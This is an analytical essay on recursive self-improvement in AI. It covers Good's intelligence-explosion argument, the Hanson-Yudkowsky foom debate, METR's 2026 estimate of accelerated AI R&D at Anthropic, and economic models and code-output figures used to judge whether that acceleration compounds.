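# Recursive self-improvement as a claim about the speed of AI development, and how the public receives it

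## What recursive self-improvement claims about the speed of AI progress

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems improve the process of building their successors, which then improve it further. People care about RSI mainly because each advance in AI could speed up the research that leads to the next. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Readers disagreed about whether this was the start of RSI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thought that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, while Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, saw almost no evidence of the kind of recursion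 that frightens people.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, briefly described recursive self-improvement in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He argued that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. The most widely cited version, usually dated 1965, comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) and has four steps.

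1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good named this the "intelligence explosion".

He added that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

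Given the definition, the first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth does not follow from them alone. "Better" might mean a gain of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on forever. Every machine would then beat the one before, but none would ever get more than 20 points ahead of the starting point. Good also doesn't say whether a round of improvement would take a week or a decade, and an "intelligence explosion" in the modern sense (each round comes faster than the last, and capability goes far past the human level) depends on how long the rounds take.

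The 1965 argument starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, and nobody in the November 2026 dispute thought Anthropic had one. The 1959 version, which uses the vaguer phrase "good enough", is closer to the current debate about AI that can help design the next system while people are still better at parts of the job.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, also wanted a lower starting point than Good's. In a passage that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He did not think this avoided the hard part, because a seed AI would gain from its own efforts only once it had some intelligence to apply to them.

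In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how suddenly such a system would pull ahead, and whether it would be one system or many. They used the word "foom" for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. The firm keeps the improvements to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools help to make tools, but said such bursts usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could improve one another in a tight loop. In 1968 Engelbart's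 team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was about as good a chance as an UberTool could get, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and asked why a small team of AI minds should be an exception.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the part that mattered, the human brain. Science builds on science, but the brain that does the discovering stays the same, so he called it a protected level. An AI able to redesign itself would have no protected level, and past growth rates would therefore be a poor guide to its progress. He expected milder changes to have smaller effects. For example, a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might bring the economy's doubling time to about seven years. Some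 objected that each further step might need exponentially more work. He replied that evolution had exerted roughly constant pressure on the human lineage and had not needed exponentially more time for each step, though he admitted that he was reasoning by analogy. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory, while he himself was relying on long-tested social science.

Neither man had data on the question in dispute, but Yudkowsky made a prediction that later evidence could bear on. According to the rerun summary of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from December 2008, a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or "foom" when turned on itself, and anything resembling human-scale progress is extremely unlikely. A company that improves its models twice as fast, with human researchers still doing some of the work, fits neither outcome.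 Yudkowsky could fairly answer that nobody has yet turned the process fully on itself, but in that case the 2026 evidence does little to support or undermine his prediction.

### What the term had come to mean by 2026

A seed AI was supposed to improve itself by rewriting its own source code. Present models don't fit that picture well, because their abilities lie in billions of numbers set during training, and no person or machine improves a model by editing those numbers one by one. But a model can do some of the work of the people who train the next model, so the loop of self-improvement can run through a company's research department.

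Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) presents the argument made by Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought. Perhaps only dozens of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. A company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it, and each generation could, in theory, design the next.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) spread widely on social media in June 2026, after Anthropic published figures on AI in its own software engineering, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. News reports in November used a much stricter definition. *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), a Reuters story published by CNA, defines RSI as AI systems building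 more powerful versions of themselves without human intervention. RSI had not begun by that definition, but by a loose enough one it had been going on for years, because AI researchers have long used AI in their work. Some of the disagreement over METR's finding is about what RSI means.

Four claims travel under the name, each stronger than the one before:

1. AI does part of the work of building AI.
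2. This help raises the rate at which models improve.
3. The higher rate compounds, so that faster progress makes progress faster again.
4. The loop runs without people.

### AI does part of the work

Logs of which code a model wrote, or comparisons of how long researchers take on similar tasks with and without AI, are enough to support this claim. The usual measure is uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. An engineer who finishes in one day a job that used to take five has an uplift of five on that job.

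It does not follow that models improve five times faster, or faster at all. Lambert uses Amdahl's law, from computer architecture, to explain why. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before because the other work has not changed, and no further gain in coding will help. A bottleneck is whatever limits progress while the other inputs grow.

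Computation is a likely bottleneck. AI companies use some of it to train the models they mean to use or sell (training compute) and some to try out research ideas, often at small scale (experiment compute). If a team has a hundred ideas a week but only enough chips to test ten, AI that raises the hundred to a thousand will help very little unless it also picks better ideas to test.

### The help raises the rate of progress

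To support the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, an investigator has to show that the rate of progress has risen and give some reason to credit AI for the rise. A new record on a test is not evidence of this, because models got better every year before AI was much use in making them. If a company's models gain 10 points on a fixed scale in one year and 20 in the next, the rate has doubled. But the company may also have bought more chips, hired more people or had a lucky idea, and the investigator has to rule these out or subtract their effects.

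Progress is hard to measure on a fixed scale because models soon reach the top of any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score per model, so old and new models can be compared even where few tests suit both. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ, but his best guess was that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks in which a model acts over many steps. A change of pace on one index may therefore not appear on the other.

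METR uses a different scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that METR took tasks ranging from a second's work to a full day's and rated the difficulty of each by how long a human expert needs for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures are human working times, so they measure how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run.

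Uplift and acceleration can be very far apart, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, has tried to estimate the gap. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from two terms. A compute multiplier is an algorithmic advance that gives the same capability for less training compute; a method that needs half the compute is a multiplier of two. Effective compute is the product:

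effective compute = training compute × accumulated compute multipliers

A company that triples its training compute and finds algorithms that use compute twice as efficiently has six times the effective compute it had before. If hardware and algorithms normally contribute equally to growth, one unit each per year, doubling the pace requires four units a year instead of two. If hardware still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their usual rate. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are both uncertain.

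Cotra then estimates how much more research labour this faster algorithmic progress would require. She assumes that researchers' labour and experiment compute matter about equally. In the simplest model, this makes algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour when the chips stay fixed. Tripling the rate of progress then takes nine times the labour, and her range becomes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Her final estimate is roughly tenfold, which she calls very uncertain.

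Her figure is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, but the match adds little support. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence because they were given with little effort and because one person's uplift is not a company's acceleration. Still, if Cotra's assumptions are even roughly right, the gap between the two measures is large, and a tenfold uplift may describe the same situation as a doubled pace.

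### The higher rate compounds

A car that accelerates from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour may or may not go on to reach 200. Similarly, a single doubling in the rate of AI progress could be the start of a runaway or a one-off step to a new steady pace. The evidence still missing for a runaway would be a rate that keeps rising through several generations of models while the number of chips and staff grows no faster than before, with signs that each generation's help with research caused the next rise.

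Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But rising uplift is weak evidence of compounding because, by her own account, ideas get harder to find, so uplift has to rise just to keep the pace of progress level. Whether it rises fast enough to speed progress up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is a question for economic models.

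Lambert, writing earlier in 2026, expects that improvements will not compound. He argues that RSI in the full sense needs a closed loop that yields a larger improvement each time and loses no efficiency. He grants that models are becoming central to making models, but expects friction to prevent the full loop. Many copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, and a researcher who can keep three or four agents busy will struggle to think of useful tasks for three hundred. So he predicted "lossy self-improvement", with progress closer to linear than exponential. METR's finding of a steeper line counts against this prediction but is far from refuting it, because he also expected a large gain in 2026 as companies used AI to refine their whole workflow. If the line steepened again, that would seriously weaken his view.

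### The loop runs without people

Evidence of recursive self-improvement would be a system that plans its successor, chooses and runs the experiments, trains the new model and delivers a better one, without people setting its tasks or stepping in when it goes wrong. Fast or even compounding progress does not show this, since people may be directing every round. A system could also build its successors alone but slowly. METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model, according to a Reuters report published by CNA.

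Ball distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, and railways carried the equipment for laying more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says this has never happened, as far as anyone knows; even human beings do not design better brains for their children. He reads METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion, which he thinks could make AI capabilities rise faster over the coming year or so than they ever have.

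Weak recursion is compatible with the first three claims, and strong recursion is the fourth. The distinction is useful for answering anyone who hears "AI speeds up AI research" and concludes that people have lost control of it. But Ball's examples are less reassuring than they seem. Iron never took over any of the smith's thinking, and a railway does not survey its own route. An AI system that proposes an experiment, runs it and interprets the result has taken on some of the designing, which is the part Yudkowsky said had always stayed fixed. Between a model that fixes bugs and one that builds its successor alone, there are many cases in which people choose the goal and AI does more and more of the work to reach it. Ball's definitions count nearly all of these cases as "weak".

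In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" is. Whether self-improvement has occurred depends on the answer. When Claude writes code that helps to train the next Claude, the first Claude does not change. If the self is the model, nothing has improved itself. If it is the whole company, including its staff, chips and data, then self-improvement is real but ordinary, because firms have long used their products to make better ones.

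Salvaggio argues that each automated loop replaces human judgement at a particular task with a signal of what counts as better, and that the improvement can be no better than that signal. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But he argues that a model cannot yet produce such signals, or change them when they stop being useful, equally well across the different layers of its own construction. He expects a closed loop without fresh variety from outside to behave like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. Ball makes a similar point when he asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks" on which METR found the doubling. He suspects that it is very often Anthropic's researchers, working to objectives that its managers and executives have set.

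## Economic models: when the loop accelerates and when it fades

Better AI software gives a company more research labour, which finds more improvements. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Whether progress compounds depends on which effect grows faster. Economists who study this usually start from an equation Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth.

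### The growth condition

Let A be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much work it gets out of a fixed number of chips. Let S be the research input, which for now means labour. The equation is

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research input. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make the software improve twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make it improve only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once the software is twice as good.

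Now suppose that AI does all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows, although the software still improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant.

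Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With λ − β = 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the sixth takes six months. With λ − β = −0.2, each takes about 1.15 times as long, and the sixth takes two years. In the first case the equation fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, which is impossible in a real system, so the equation must stop holding at some point. It still shows how small a difference in the exponents separates runaway growth from a slowdown.

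In the economy as a whole, the loop clearly slows down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same equation with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. With these values, even if research input rose in proportion to technology, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before. Technology has kept growing since 1930 because research effort grew by about 4% a year. For the loop to accelerate in AI research, ideas in AI software would have to get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general.

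### Estimates of the ratio

The condition that λ exceeds β means that λ/β is greater than 1, and this ratio is easier to measure than either exponent. If software has improved at a steady rate, growth in research input must have just offset the loss of easy ideas. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the research input. A ratio of 1.5 means the software doubles one and a half times for each doubling of the input.

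Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared the two growth rates, using the number of human researchers to stand for research effort, and found that software was probably improving faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made a new estimate and collected several older ones:

| What the estimate is based on | Central λ/β | Range |
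|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli's own, mainly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models stays above it.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast AI would progress if central estimates of this kind were right. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They used averages across three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make each doubling take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about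 a year and a half, at which point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Keeping the same ratio but using a λ of 0.75 stretches the tenfold rise to about two and a half years, which would still be extremely fast. The ratio therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon depends on the gap between the two exponents, which is harder to estimate.

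Chan and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the ratio. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to software may have needed bigger computers. With a fixed number of chips, the true ratio would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise the ratio. The count of researchers is also rough, since one set of estimates just counted the people who had published papers in a field. I would not rely much on a ratio of 1.2 measured this way.

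### When AI does only part of the research

In the models discussed so far, AI does all the research. Tadepalli, who works at the AI policy institute GovAI, drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

In the model, progress accelerates without limit only if two conditions hold, one on the cost of running AI and one on the range of tasks it can do. If AI gets cheaper to run but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it takes on new tasks without getting cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. AI never has to automate research completely, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

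To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. If a model can do every task up to a certain length, and we know how research work is distributed across task lengths, a longer horizon translates into a larger automated share. On his figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. The capability ratio comes out at 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, and the efficiency ratio at 1.07, barely above it. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

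The capability figure looks too reassuring to me. It rests on the assumption that only length makes a research task hard for AI, but choosing the next experiment may take a good researcher ten minutes and still be the last thing AI learns to do well. The efficiency result is more useful. Existing estimates of how quickly models get cheaper to run differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

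### Experiments need chips too

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so research has at least two inputs, labour and experiment compute. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends heavily on how easily one can replace the other.

In a Cobb-Douglas production function, extra labour always raises research output, but by less and less. With equal weights, research output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, the scarcer input limits output. The table shows how research output changes when labour grows and experiment compute stays fixed.

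| Labour multiplied by | Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | Poor substitution | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 1 |

The middle column of results uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This number measures how easily inputs can replace each other. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 when inputs cannot replace each other. At 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double the output.

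Cobb-Douglas also makes the growth condition harder to meet. With equal weights, doubling A doubles AI labour but raises research output by a factor of only √2. The ratio λ/β therefore has to be above 2 instead of 1, and no central estimate in the earlier table is that high. One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which lowers the threshold again.

That reply fails if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms then make the training runs and the experiments more powerful together, so the number of useful tests a company can run stays the same. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated both cases in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the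 loop. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution was close to 0, and extra labour did almost nothing without extra chips. Their data on wages and research compute were thin, so the result mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on the size of the experiments.

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. History is some evidence against compute being a hard limit, though. The ratio of chips to researchers has changed enormously over the past decade, and if the two were poor substitutes, a shortage of one or the other should have stopped progress by now. This argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because their number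 has changed much less than the number of chips. But researchers can extrapolate from small runs to large ones, and nobody knows how much better they could get at it.

Progress might also fade if companies stopped adding compute, even with a huge supply of AI researchers, because some algorithms may pay off only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that algorithms for the main training run improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. They respond that researchers looked for large-scale ideas because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers who knew that their chips were fixed might look for different ideas and find them.

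### Why the feedback fell short in one calibration

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, extend Jones's equation in steps. They first let AI capability add to research, then add limits from data, the compute used for experiments, and the compute that runs AI researchers. Later versions separate abilities that help AI research from abilities that matter to the wider economy, allow AI to improve only some algorithms, and let AI's earnings pay for more chips.

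The central loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models and back to better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, so one weak link weakens all of it. With the number of people and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

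They set the first term at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The third term comes from the ECI, where each doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. Research effort therefore has to double over the same 4.5 points, or rise about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, the paper compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumed that the earlier model gave no uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift for their work with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. This is well short of the 15% needed for the feedback to sustain itself, so the paper concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough.

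Some of the numbers could change a lot. The return to research assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold for all kinds of algorithmic progress together. With tenfold, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. But the 9% is generous. The paper describes the fourfold uplift as very likely an overestimate, and that uplift covers only what people get done, which is one part of research effort. If labour accounts for half of that effort, the gain is about 4% per point. I find the paper's conclusion more likely than not, but with data like these, an error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

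An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise, and the authors expect that the return has increased with newer models. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They did not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck was overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite this paper, so their statement shouldn't count as separate evidence.

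The threshold is also stricter than what a real company faces, because it assumes a fixed number of chips. A company with a better model earns or raises more money, which it can spend on more chips. Its models might then improve faster and faster, even if the software loop alone would fade.

### Testing Cotra's tenfold uplift

Cotra worked backwards from the doubled pace at Anthropic to estimate a roughly tenfold uplift for its researchers. Data in Cunningham and colleagues' paper help test her three steps.

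1. **Compute multipliers must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast.** This depends on how much of normal progress comes from training compute, which has grown four to fivefold a year. If algorithms normally improve tenfold a year, compute multipliers must grow about 2.6 times as fast to double overall progress. If they normally improve threefold, the figure is about 3.4. Cotra's range is reasonable, perhaps slightly low.

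2. **Labour must rise 4 to 9 times, the square of her wider range of 2 to 3.** The square assumes equal weights for labour and experiment compute. A company that spends its money well should spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, and one estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, labour must rise by the cube, which gives 8 to 27 times. If substitution were as poor as in the middle column of the earlier table, no amount of labour could triple the pace.

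3. **Depletion of easy ideas raises the figure to about 10.** Suppose that algorithms normally improve threefold a year, and that research input must double whenever they double just to keep the pace steady. If the pace then doubles for three months, labour has to be about 7 times its normal level by the end. If it runs at 2.5 times normal for six months, the figure is about 32. Ten is a fair guess for a short or mild speedup and too low for a longer one.

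Most of these corrections raise the required uplift above ten. That could mean AI helps Anthropic's researchers even more than Cotra thinks. I find it at least as plausible that labour contributed less than her model assumes, and that better data, extra chips or a better choice of experiments accounted for the rest.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. She distinguishes this from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people never get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have given Anthropic the same speedup.

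A large gap between uplift and pace also counts against a runaway. In Cotra's simplest version, the first doubling of the pace takes nine times the labour, and a second would take 49 times the original labour, even before the easy ideas run out. Her tenfold uplift also falls short of Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. By her square-root rule, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research effort, or about 7% a point if spread evenly over the same 16 points. But if much of the gain came with the last few models, the latest return could already be above 15%.

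### Lambert's objections, and the limits of data and time

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake" argument that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder the next step becomes. The evidence given is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This effect is real, but β already accounts for it. Patents per person can fall while the number of inventors grows, and in the loop the number of AI researchers grows with each improvement. To show that the loop fades, Lambert would need evidence from AI research, rather than from the history of patents, that β is larger than λ.

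His point about copies of a model proposing similar solutions is stronger, because it would make λ low. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their performance flattened out after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. Still, the objection applies mainly to running more copies of the same model. A faster model, or one with better judgement about what to try, doesn't have to duplicate work in this way.

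Lambert also thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set, but users may not find the new model more useful. In the training that follows a model's main run, he estimates that over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1–3% of performance, where improving one area can easily make another worse. He remembers that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of models, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

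This is consistent with the economic models. In one version, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities lag behind. In another, AI helps with only some algorithms, and progress comes in a spurt that ends when the others hold it back or when the improved ones reach a ceiling. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double in speed. Lambert could therefore be right about the long run even if the next few generations of models arrive faster than he expected.

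Data may also run short in some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have partly got around this in mathematics and coding by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, feedback may have to come from slower and more expensive real-world work.

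Training time also limits how fast the loop can run, since a large training run can take three months or more. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model with a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. The number measures how much an improvement adds to later research relative to how much harder the next improvement has become. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. With a number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, a small gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many AI researchers the company runs. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle, perhaps by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

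In Burtsev's basic model, extra money and chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company can therefore make rapid progress while the number is below 1, or pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The number can also fall again as ideas run out, which ends the runaway until someone finds a new approach. Companies also need to be considered together, because they can build on each other's work. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Both loops would fade in isolation, but the combined number is 1.1, so together the companies would keep accelerating.

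## What AI companies report about their own research

The economic models depend on how much more research the companies' staff get done with AI, and only the companies have the records to show this. Most of what they publish measures something easier, such as lines of code, finished tasks, the hours that agents ran, or how productive people feel. These figures are good evidence that AI does a large part of the work of building AI. Estimating the speed of progress from this takes several more steps, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

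### Code that Claude writes

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives the best-known figures. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The count includes only the lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is conservative because the tracing has gaps and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

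The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand, and has Claude write another 400 for a tool that nobody needs. Claude's share is now 80%, but she does no more useful work than before. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a post guessing that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. One reader objected that the quality of Anthropic's code would then have to have fallen a lot, since developers at good organisations answer for what they merge, but code can work well and still have little value.

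Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Elsewhere in the essay the baseline is 2021–2025, which includes a year when output was already rising. The average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, not just researchers. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

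The table traces how an eightfold rise in one researcher's code output would affect the speed of AI progress. The numbers in the second, third and fourth rows are illustrative. The last two rows use weights that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He models research output as staff speed to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45, and attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to bigger training runs.

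| Step | Multiple of the old level |
|---|---|
| She merges eight times as many lines | 8 |
| The same functions now take twice as many lines | 4 |
| Half of the remaining code is worth a tenth as much as her old code | 2.2 |
| Coding was half of her job, and the other half is no faster | 1.5 |
| Her experiments also need chips, and she has no more of those | 1.24 |
| A third of AI progress comes from bigger training runs | 1.16 |

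Progress ends up 16% faster. If every new line were as useful as the old ones, the second and third rows would not apply, and progress would be about 50% faster.

### Kwa's argument for an uplift above two

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the code figure still implies a large gain for researchers. He wrote the note in a personal capacity, and says that others at METR disagree and that, apart from him, only Claude checked the mathematics.

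He begins with the Cobb-Douglas function from the economic models, and uses it to combine code with everything else a researcher does. If AI helps only with code, then

uplift = M^β

where M is the multiple of code produced and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

The natural objection, based on Amdahl's law, is that faster coding can speed up research only so much because researchers still need time to think. Kwa replies that a researcher limited in this way would not have produced eight times as much code. Suppose code and thinking were useful only in fixed proportions, and she used to split her time equally between them. Even if coding became instantaneous, she could at most double her thinking time, so she could use only twice as much code. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence that researchers found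 at least some of the extra code worth having.

He then lets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work vary, and calculates what else would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
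| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the top row, AI makes coding so fast that people have almost their whole week for other work. In the bottom row, the speed-up is modest, but people spend nearly all their time on work that AI speeds up. The uplift is similar in both rows, partly by luck. The first-order effect of the elasticity is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is close to that.

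The result is more sensitive to β. If coding took less than a third of a researcher's time, the uplift in the Cobb-Douglas version is below two, because eight to the power of one third is two. Kwa set β to one half because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

Kwa also considers what happens if AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. That lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. The uplift falls further if AI uses more lines of code for the same function. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer by the central estimate of 1.83 times, the eightfold rise in output shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that the code has lengthened by much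 more than a factor of two. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when Claude already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level in the next two quarters.

The lucky cancellation also weakens when M is smaller. If the true rise in code is fourfold, the same formulas give an uplift of 2.14 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.87 at an elasticity of 2, so Kwa's threshold falls between the two estimates.

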